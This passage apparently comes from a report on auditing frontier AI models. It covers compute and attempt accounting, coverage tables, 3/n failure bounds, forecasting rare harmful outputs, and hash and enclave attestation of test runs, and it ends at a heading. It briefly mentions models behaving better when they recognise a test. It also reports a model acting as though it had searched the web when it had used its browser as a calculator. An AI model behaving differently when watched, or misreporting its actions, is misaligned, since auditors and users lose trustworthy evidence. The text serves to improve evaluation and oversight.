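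The number of attempts is easier to understand but still ambiguous, because "five attempts" can describe tests with or without feedback on the model's answers. McFadyen and colleagues gave each model five attempts at every task in each version of their main experiment, but the model could submit up to 999 answers within one attempt. In some attempts, they told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, resubmitting answers added 25.2 percentage points to the score when the model got this feedback and 9.3 points when it didn't.

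Recording effort in dollars makes it possible to compare an audit with what an attacker might spend, but prices change. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested models on 68 unsolved mathematical problems with a limit of $300 per problem. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so Epoch used the prices of an older model. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that hit the $300 limit had cost $545 to $572. They recalculated the costs and removed one solution that had cost $405. The correction couldn't undo every effect of the error, because the model could see how much of its budget remained and had planned its work around the wrong number.

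Running time is the least reliable of the four measures. A model may run slowly because the developer's servers are busy, and ten one-hour attempts may take ten hours in sequence or one hour in parallel. Auditors still need to report time limits because they can affect results. To compare tests with different kinds of limits, McFadyen and colleagues counted the tokens their own models had used by the time each limit would have applied. A 3.3-hour limit on one software test came to about 7.3 million tokens, and a 250-turn limit on another came to about 16 million. A faster model, or one that writes more, would give different numbers.

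### Reconciling the auditor's count with the developer's

Suppose an auditor reports that it tested a model on 400 tasks, with five attempts at each and a budget of 1 million tokens per attempt. This implies

400 × 5 × 1,000,000 = 2 billion tokens

The developer's meter shows 1.2 billion. Perhaps the auditor did only 60% of what it claimed, but there are also innocent explanations, and the two totals alone can't settle the matter. The auditor needs a log with an entry for every attempt. Each entry should give the task, the version of the model, the start and end times, the limits, the tokens of each type, and why the attempt ended. In this invented case, the log accounts for the whole difference:

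| What the log shows | Attempts | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Used the full budget | 1,565 | 1,565 |
| Solved the task and stopped early | 300 | 120 |
| Crashed | 75 | 15 |
| Never started | 60 | 0 |
| **Total in the log** | **2,000** | **1,700** |
| Cached tokens, which this meter leaves out | | −500 |
| **Developer's meter** | | **1,200** |

Cached tokens make up most of the gap. When an agent sends the same history again, the developer's servers can reuse earlier calculations. Developers typically charge less for these tokens and may list them separately. The model still had that text to work with, so the 500 million cached tokens do not mean that tests were skipped. Another 180 million tokens went unused because the model solved tasks before its budget ran out, which is also no reason to doubt the auditor.

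The remaining 120 million tokens are a real shortfall. The 75 crashed attempts used only 15 million of their 75 million tokens, and the 60 attempts that never started used none. If those 60 were all five attempts at 12 tasks, the auditor tested the model on 388 tasks and should not claim 400. The auditor also has to decide whether to count the attempts that crashed or never started. If it counts them, the model succeeded in 300 of 2,000 attempts, or 15%. If it leaves them out, the model succeeded in 300 of 1,865, or about 16%. The difference is small here, but it would matter more if the crashes were mostly in the longest and most dangerous tasks.

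Researchers handle failed attempts differently. McFadyen and colleagues re-ran any attempt in which the model took more than 90 minutes to respond to a single request. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count additional attempts that infrastructure failures ended before they produced a result. Both choices are reasonable, but a reader needs to know how many attempts they affected.

A much worse audit could produce the same meter reading. An auditor who made three full attempts at each task instead of five, with no caching, would use exactly 1.2 billion tokens. If a dangerous ability shows up in 10% of a model's attempts at a task, five attempts would miss it 59% of the time and three would miss it 73% of the time. A reviewer with both logs could easily detect this by counting the attempts.

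The meter can also record more tokens than the auditor reported. The auditor may have used some of the extra tokens to test the software or grade answers, or may have run the whole set of tests several times and published only one run. If the published run found no problems but an unpublished run did, leaving that run out would be a serious omission.

Outsiders can sometimes use published figures to check reported spending. Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of GPT-6 Astra's official run at roughly $20,000, about the price of 68 attempts at $300 each. But if around 65 attempts hit the limit and really cost $545 to $572 each, the total was closer to $36,000 or $38,000. The $20,000 seems to be the intended budget rather than the amount spent. The discrepancy doesn't change the score, and outsiders can notice it only because the paper is so open about the pricing problem.

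### How the budget changes the result

A test stops when the model solves the task, gives up or runs out of budget. If the budget is too small, the auditor may report that a model can't do a task that it could have done with a larger budget. In AISI's simulation The Last Ones, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

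An auditor who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would therefore have found that no model could complete the attack, although Mythos Preview completed it with 100 million. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* adds that the model was still making progress at that limit and would probably have done better with more tokens. For the newer version, McFadyen and colleagues found that progress levelled off before 100 million tokens.

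Smaller cyber tasks show a similar pattern. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain required more tokens than the last. Runs cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60, but a reliable result takes many tasks and several attempts at each.

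AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take skilled humans longer, so a limited token budget cuts off long tasks first. Roughly, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week of work takes billions. This pattern comes only from cyber and software tasks, and individual tasks vary a lot, but it suggests that a small budget is most misleading about the long, complicated attacks that auditors worry about most. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the longest cyber tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

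More compute doesn't always help. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that other researchers usually use with much larger ones:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
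| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Models differ widely around these averages, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests are small partly because researchers already use generous budgets for them. That explanation doesn't apply to HealthBench, where the usual budget is tiny and a budget 625 times as large still made almost no difference. AISI suspects that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack.

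An auditor can test whether its budget was large enough by looking at how fast the score was still rising at the end. McFadyen and colleagues calculate this as

*g* = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀(2)

where *y*(*B*) is the score with the full budget *B* and *y*(*B*/2) is the score with half of it. The result is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in budget would add if the score kept rising at the same rate. If a model solved 40% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, *g* would be about 10, and the auditor should not treat 43% as the model's limit. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak when *g* is below 1. On this measure, all ten models they looked at were still improving on AISI's smaller cyber tasks when the budget ran out.

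A model may not have reached its limit when its curve flattens, because better tools or a different way of dividing the compute might still help. An auditor can use the same 50 million tokens for one long attempt or ten shorter ones. Shorter attempts worked relatively well for exam-style questions and least well for tasks where the model has to build on its earlier steps. The record should therefore show both the total compute and how the auditor divided it.

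A compute budget that was enough last year may be too small now. Newer models generally gain more from extra compute, though AISI notes that they do worse than their predecessors on a minority of tasks. A low limit can still be sensible for tracking progress over time. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens for this purpose, because it makes old and new models comparable and because the newest models would otherwise solve nearly everything. AISI says this limit understates what the newest models can do, so it would be a poor basis for claiming that a model is safe.

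Epoch's mathematical problems show how much a result can depend on persistence. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied all 68 of them, and all were unsolved when Epoch compiled the set in August 2026. In the official run, each of five models had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

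Epoch then made more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, the model solved five problems. It solved one of the three extra problems in two of four attempts, and each of the other two in one of three attempts. Even with the same large budget, a single attempt could easily have missed them. One of the solutions took 84 hours and cost $1,384, so the official limits would have ruled it out.

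The extra attempts were not systematic, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn against treating them as a score. They also provide a rare record of unsuccessful effort, with 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and no solutions, so readers can at least see how hard Epoch tried. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. These solutions show how quickly the claim that no AI has solved a problem can go out of date, but they are not evidence that GPT-6 Astra could have solved the problems with a bigger budget.

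Irregular suggests choosing a budget based on the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish anything, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once most of the extra money goes to hopeless attempts. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good guide to what an ordinary criminal might spend. To support a claim that a model can't do something, an auditor should usually test with a larger budget, because a government or a determined group might be willing to pay much more.

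### What auditors disclose, and how much time they get

Auditors disclose more about compute than about staff hours. For Mythos Preview, AISI published the number of runs and the token limit for each set of tests: five runs of up to 50 million tokens on the harder self-contained tasks, and ten of up to 100 million on The Last Ones. It also disclosed that some older models had fewer runs at the highest limit, but it did not publish staff hours. Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers, mentions flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in tests on weapons of mass destruction. AISI wants evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, and says some now do so, but inconsistently.

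Figures for staff time are much rarer. Readers can calculate one for the Hugging Face inquiry. Its three researchers were on site for six days, so they worked at most 18 person-days there, plus any work they did elsewhere.

Outside testers' access before a release has ranged from none to more than 20 business days, and there are signs that developers have shortened it. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to assess some of its latest models, compared with months previously. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into their work. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That may well be true of standard tests, but automation helps less with problems nobody has thought of yet. In a smaller and better-documented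 case, SecureBio lost one of its five days with GPT-6 Astra.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) contains the most specific official rules on evaluators' resources for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Developers can voluntarily use the Code to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Those who sign it promise to have independent outsiders evaluate their models for the most serious risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any.

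Evaluators must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. Because this is an example and not a strict minimum, a developer could argue that a familiar test needs less. The 20 days include analysis as well as access to the model, so ten days of access and ten more to study the results might satisfy the Code.

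The Code is less precise about compute. Its section on resources sets no number of tokens, attempts or staff hours. It requires "adequate" budgets, including for long, parallel and repeated runs, and enough engineering support for evaluators to find bugs and refusals that could lower a model's score. Evaluators must also be as skilled at bringing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. An auditor could use this requirement to argue for a bigger budget, since a well-funded attacker would use more than 2.5 million tokens.

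Staffing must also be adequate, but a developer may rely on an outside evaluator's own assurance that it is, so the developer would not have to ask for timesheets.

The Code also bars a developer from storing or analysing what evaluators send to the model, or what it answers, without the evaluators' express permission. This stops the developer from learning the tests and preparing future models for them. But the developer may then have token counts and times but no transcripts to compare with the auditor's log. The developer and auditor could agree in advance that the developer will keep only the counts and the auditor will keep the full transcripts for a reviewer.

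### How auditors could pad the records

An auditor who wants to look thorough can inflate the records of staff hours and compute without inventing anything, so the dates, accounts and working papers would all match. Staff can leave sessions open, hold long meetings, or spend three days on a routine test that needs one. A firm can also assign junior staff to rerun standard tests and report their hours alongside those of its experts.

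Compute is even easier to pad. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so a billion extra tokens might cost only a few hundred dollars, about as much as two hours of work at $200 an hour. An auditor could repeat easy tests, add long irrelevant documents to prompts, or let an agent continue after it has obviously failed. Some padding would be unintentional. An auditor who used the larger budget on HealthBench could truthfully report up to 625 times the usual compute, despite having learned almost nothing from the extra tokens.

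Some padding is easy to detect. McFadyen and colleagues used a second model to stop an attempt when three or more answers in a row meant the same thing, and a reviewer could search an auditor's logs for repetition in a similar way. Comparing the records of staff hours and compute also helps. If an auditor produced 2,000 transcripts and its staff spent 40 hours reading, they had an average of 72 seconds per transcript. They must have skimmed, read only a sample or left most of the reading to software, and the auditor should state which in its report.

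Padding is harder to detect when it benefits both the auditor and the developer. The developer's meter is useful because the auditor doesn't control it, but a developer who wants a reassuring report also gains if the audit looks thorough. Such a developer has no reason to complain about a billion wasted tokens, and could overstate the total itself. Attestation, in which hardware signs a record of what it ran, would make it harder to invent runs, but 5,000 versions of the same useless prompt would still produce valid signed records.

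## Measuring what the tests covered

Readers of an audit that found no problems need to know its coverage as well as the hours and compute it used. Coverage is the share of the relevant risks, systems, settings and situations that the tests reached. Without knowing the full set, nobody can tell how much the auditor left out.

### Building the denominator

An auditor can build a layered list of what it could have tested, starting with areas of risk. Brundage and colleagues use four: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Within each area, harm could occur in many ways. For example, a model might help an attacker find a flaw in a program, or carry out the whole attack itself.

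The next layers are the models and versions the developer runs, and the settings and tools each one has, such as filters or web search. After that are the languages people use and the kinds of people who use the models, since a virologist and a teenager will ask different questions. The last layer is the number of attempts at each case.

These layers multiply quickly. Four risk areas with ten routes to harm each, five versions, 20 combinations of settings and tools, and 30 languages make 120,000 cases. At 3,000 attempts per case, the auditor would need 360 million attempts. In practice it has to choose a sample, and a coverage table can show readers what it chose. This one is for an imagined audit:

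| How harm could come about | Public chatbot | Agent with code and web tools | Internal version without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model helps someone fix a dangerous laboratory procedure | Tested: 300 questions in ten languages | Partly tested: English only | Tested: 500 questions from virologists |
| Model finds flaws in software | Tested: 400 tasks, five attempts each | Tested: 400 tasks, five attempts each | Partly tested: one attempt each |
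| Model carries out a long attack on a network | Not applicable: no tools | Partly tested: stopped at 10 million tokens | Untested |
| Model deletes or leaks a user's files | Not applicable: no access to files | Partly tested: 50 staged tasks | Untested |
| Outsider steals the model's weights | Untested | Untested | Untested |

Of the 13 cells that apply, the auditor fully tested four, or 31%. But this percentage is easy to manipulate. If the software tasks cover five programming languages, the auditor could split that row into five and claim to have tested 12 of 25 cells, or 48%, without running any new tests. The cells also differ in importance, and one untested cell could matter more than all the tested ones together.

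For these reasons, the auditor should publish the table itself and settle its rows and columns before seeing any results. Brundage and colleagues recommend fixing test protocols in advance for a similar reason. They also want auditors to explain what they excluded, because a developer's refusal to give access means something different from a shortage of time. Even a complete table only covers dangers that someone thought to list, and estimating how many are missing is much harder.

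### One attempt or 10,000

The word "tested" can hide big differences in the number of attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models without trying to bypass their safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

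Another AI model judged the answers, and its mistakes would add up over so many attempts. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find a harmful answer to about 63% of requests even if the model never gave one. Olmo's figure was much lower, so the judge was probably more accurate than this, but its errors could still explain some of the increase.

Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A cell based on one wording of each question therefore covers much less than it seems to.

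### What 3,000 clean trials can support

Suppose the chatbot in the first cell of the table gave a safe answer to all 3,000 prompts. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

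If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1% at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10 million similar requests would produce 10,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't rule out 10,000. An auditor would need about 3 million trials without a failure to show that the model fails less than once in a million requests.

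Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact formula for small medical trials. They warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no bad effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the 3/*n* rule but also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm.

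In an AI audit, the bound on the failure rate depends partly on who or what grades the answers. If the grading software recognises only 60% of failures, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.17%, or 17,000 failures in 10 million requests. Running the same software again helps little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same AI model gave only as much information as about 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings.

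The result also depends on what the auditor counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions. The narrowest includes only harmful answers, the next adds any answer that should have been a refusal, and the broadest adds gibberish. An auditor could truthfully report no failures under the narrowest definition and hundreds under the broadest.

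### When trials resemble one another

The 3,000 prompts in the example are 300 questions in ten languages. If the chatbot handles a question safely in English, it will probably handle it safely in French too, so the French version adds less information than a new question would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives translated questions as an example of trials that are not independent. If the ten versions of a question always produce the same result, they count as a single observation.

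Statisticians correct for this with the "design effect", as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the average number of trials in a group, and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials they are worth. For the 3,000 prompts, with ten in each group, the bound changes roughly as follows:

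| Correlation within each group | Independent trials | 95% upper bound | Failures it allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,579 | 0.19% | 19,000 |
| 0.5 | 545 | 0.55% | 55,000 |
| 1 | 300 | 1.0% | 100,000 |

Larger groups of related prompts reduce the effective sample size further. If the auditor had instead written 25 prompts from each template, even a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template would make 3,000 trials only as informative as about 880 independent ones.

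An auditor can't estimate this correlation from a clean result, because every trial came out the same. The auditor has to use a figure from a similar test that did produce failures, or assume a cautious one. There is some evidence from an older model that failures cluster. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 in which four of 328 prompts produced an answer that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. For one of those four prompts, about half of the sampled answers scored that way.

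The translations are still useful because they test the model in more languages, and its safeguards may be weaker in some of them. But the auditor shouldn't count the translations as 3,000 independent trials.

### When tests differ from real use

The 3/*n* bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Auditors often choose prompts that are likely to make a model fail, so the model may fail less often in ordinary use. But it may fail more often, because real users do things no tester thought of and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

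*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI tried to make its tests more like real use. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release.

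Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Among those whose rates changed by at least half, their method predicted the direction of change more reliably than tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. However, its forecasts of the rates were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The largest error was for cases where the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product, not to changes in what users asked.

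Outside auditors don't normally have access to a developer's private conversations. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. An auditor could therefore use public chats for a rough estimate, at least for ordinary conversation.

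A test can miss rare failures if it includes too few conversations, even if they are realistic. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 90% chance of missing it.

### Forecasting rare failures

Auditors can sometimes estimate the risk of a rare failure before they have seen one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this by measuring each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces a failure. A prompt that the model refused might still have had a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer. The highest elicitation probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows.

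The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*

Here 1/*n* is the share of prompts with a score of *ψ* or higher, while *a* and *b* are the numbers that make the line fit best. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the most dangerous prompt in a larger set.

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 prompts and finds that the top 10 each cause a failure at least 0.01% of the time, and the top one at least 0.1% of the time. If the line through these two points continues, the best of 10,000 prompts should cause a failure about 0.6% of the time, and the best of 100,000 about 2%. If the auditor had tried each of its 1,000 prompts only once, it would almost certainly have seen no failures.

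To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how well the most effective prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would work against four Claude models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some were much further off, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

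Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, such as an instruction for making chlorine gas. Jones and colleagues could calculate that probability directly from the probabilities the model gave to each word. An outside auditor would need grey-box access to do this, and the calculation would not count the same instruction worded differently. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and looked for a key word. This needs only black-box access, but even 1,000 prompts would require at least 100,000 answers.

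The forecasts also rest on only ten prompts, so an unlucky sample can make them inaccurate. Jones and colleagues tested them on sets of prompts up to 1,000 times as large as the original sample, while developers' models answer billions of requests. The researchers also assumed that future prompts would come from the same source as the test prompts, although real attackers change their approach when something fails. The method can therefore make the estimate for a tested cell in the coverage table more precise, but it cannot provide an estimate for an untested cell.

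An auditor with white-box access can use fewer samples to estimate the probability that a prompt elicits a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues steer the model's activations to make harmful answers more common. They then weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the steered model would. The average weight, with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates how often the original model would answer harmfully. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000.

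In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated, using as few as 200 tests, how often models, including GPT-5.4, produced excessively long answers. Their method needs only black-box access because it searches in stages. Suppose one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long answer, and three in ten of that second group produce a runaway answer. The probability of a runaway answer is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. But their software generates the prompts from random numbers, and they say the results are for comparing models under fixed conditions, not for predicting failures in real use.

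### Right about the part, wrong about the company

None of these methods helps if the auditor tested the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when people draw the wrong conclusion about a whole company from an audit of one part of it. They describe four such errors, and a coverage table can expose or hide each one, depending on its rows and columns.

One error is to test only the developer's best-behaved system. A developer may also have research models, versions customised for particular clients, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. In the imagined audit, the third column shows the gaps in testing of the internal version. Deleting that column would reduce the number of untested cells from five to two. At AAL-1, a developer could remove a column by not mentioning a system. Records of how the developer uses its computing hardware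 might reveal the omission, but Brundage and colleagues say this kind of accounting is technically difficult.

Settings can also change after the audit. The developer might relax a filter, add a tool or send some users' questions to a different model without renaming the product. If the auditor's table lists the exact settings and the date, not just the product's name, someone can compare them with the live product. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-2 auditors to check statistically whether the model they tested is the one the developer has released.

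Safe parts can combine into something unsafe. A model might refuse to plan a whole attack but answer a series of harmless-looking questions in separate chats, and an agent or a person could then combine the answers. A coverage table is poor at revealing this risk because an auditor can fill in every cell without testing any components together. The table could include combinations, but 20 components make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Wider tests are also harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that moving from one model to a system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation to the result. Testing parts separately can also overstate risk, since good controls can make a model with worrying abilities fairly safe to use.

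The fourth error is confusing the security of the product with the security of the company. The public chatbot may have careful login checks and abuse monitoring while the model's weights are on a poorly protected server. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested, so a weakness in the last row of the table could make a clean result in the first row almost irrelevant. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers. An auditor hired only to test the model's behaviour might leave out the last row, and readers would have no sign that anything was missing.

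### When the findings expire

Coverage also shrinks as the developer updates its systems. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lose its status automatically if one of them changes significantly. If the developer in the example added web search to its chatbot, the two tested cells in the first column would need to be reviewed again. The "not applicable" cell for network attacks might become "untested", but the results for the internal version would still stand.

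If the developer replaces the model, a strict reader would no longer count the earlier trials. The auditor could re-run 300 of its 3,000 prompts, but 300 trials without a failure only bound the failure rate at 1%, even if the trials are independent. The auditor could argue that the old trials still count because the two versions are similar, but it would need evidence of that similarity. AISI's ten attempts with each version of Mythos Preview, for example, were too few to tell a real change from luck.

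Findings can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models. They caution that some of the variation may be due to changes OpenAI made during these periods, including to its system prompts (standing instructions to the model). An auditor who looked only at the model's version number would miss such changes.

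Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing different parts of a company at different intervals. An auditor might examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, and again after a release or a serious incident, while software monitors the product continuously. Aviation and information security have similar rules for keeping a certificate valid, but AI developers may update their systems far more often, and experts haven't agreed on how big a change should trigger a new review. Findings could expire every few days if the threshold is too low, while too high a threshold could leave an old clean result in place after a dangerous update. A date and version number in every cell would at least show readers which results describe a system that is no longer in use.

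## Proving by hardware and cryptography that tests were run

Suppose an audit report states that a model refused 2,990 of 3,000 dangerous requests. A reader would like proof that this model took this test and got this score. Publishing the model and the questions would let others check the result, but both sides have reasons to keep theirs secret. A developer's weights are valuable to competitors and thieves, and a public test soon loses its value because developers may train later models on it, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such training in roughly half of 31 models. An auditor who tests a model through the developer's ordinary service sends the developer every question in readable form.

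### Run logs and fingerprints

A reviewer can recalculate the score from the auditor's log of its attempts, but anyone who holds the log can delete a bad answer, change a fail to a pass, or paste in answers from another model. Checking the log against the developer's token meter may expose missing attempts, but not changed scores.

Hashes make this kind of editing detectable. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. Before running a secret test, an auditor can therefore publish its fingerprint, called a "commitment". A reviewer who later sees the test can compute its fingerprint and compare it with the published one to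 check that the auditor hasn't changed the test.

The auditor should commit to its rules as well as its questions. Suppose it planned to try 3,000 prompts and the 2,901st produced a dangerous answer. It could drop the last 100 prompts and truthfully report 2,900 trials without a failure. If it had committed to a file that fixed the number of prompts, the scoring and the reasons for stopping early, a reviewer would notice the missing prompts. If the file is short, someone could guess its contents from the hash, for example by hashing "stop after *n* prompts" with every *n* up to a million. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this.

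Hashes can protect the log during testing too. If each entry includes the hash of the previous one, changing entry 50 will change the hash of every later entry. An auditor could still rewrite the whole chain in private, or commit to ten different plans and reveal only the one that suited its results.

An append-only public log makes both tricks harder. Its operator can add entries but can't quietly change old ones, because one fingerprint is computed from all the entries and outsiders keep copies of it. The log is usually built as a "Merkle tree", in which the operator hashes the entries in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint is left. Proving that an entry is one of a million then takes only about 20 hashes. An auditor that sends the log the latest fingerprint of its own records every hour can rewrite at most the past hour of them. If it has to register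 all its plans there under its own name, readers can count them.

These methods cost almost nothing and work for models of any size, including agents that run for days. But an invented answer gets as valid a fingerprint as a real one, so readers still have to trust whoever writes the entries unless someone repeats a sample of the tests.

### How sealed hardware signs a result

A trusted execution environment, or "enclave", can produce evidence that a particular program ran. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that authenticates the key. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory. According to Anthropic, even the core of the operating system can't read that memory, and debugging tools that could monitor or alter the program don't work inside the enclave. When software loads, the chip takes its fingerprint and signs it. Anyone can check this signed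 statement, called an attestation, against the manufacturer's certificate and the fingerprint of the software they expected.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around such hardware. It works as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. An enclave starts from a public copy of its software, creates a new encryption key and publishes an attestation that covers both. The developer and the auditor each check it.
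3. The developer encrypts the model so that only this enclave can read it, and the auditor does the same with its code and questions.
4. The enclave takes fingerprints of the model, code and questions. It runs the test in an isolated area, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements.
5. The chip signs a statement that ties these fingerprints to a single overall result, and the statement goes into a public log. The model and questions stay secret.
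6. When the developer later offers the model to users, it loads it into another enclave, which compares the model's fingerprint with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Users get a signed statement with each answer that links it to the audited model and its score.

The sixth step addresses the risk that a developer has one model audited and sells another. It works only if the developer runs its product in enclaves, and even a harmless update to the model changes the fingerprint.

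Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run large models. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with its weights compressed to four bits each to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice knowledge questions, summaries and toxic conversations.

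The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed copy on a GPU, so a million tokens would take more than six days instead of about 83 minutes. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's headline figure is 21.7 times, but this matches its results for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave about doubled the cost, and the lack of a GPU accounts for the rest.

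The design lets a developer submit a compressed model for audit, along with an attestation that it came from the full model. The attestation does not show that the two behave alike. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly and the uncompressed one 58.9%, though they also ran with different settings. If compression makes a model less capable, a test that finds no dangerous ability in the compressed model may not apply to the version people use.

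### The pilots with Anthropic and Google

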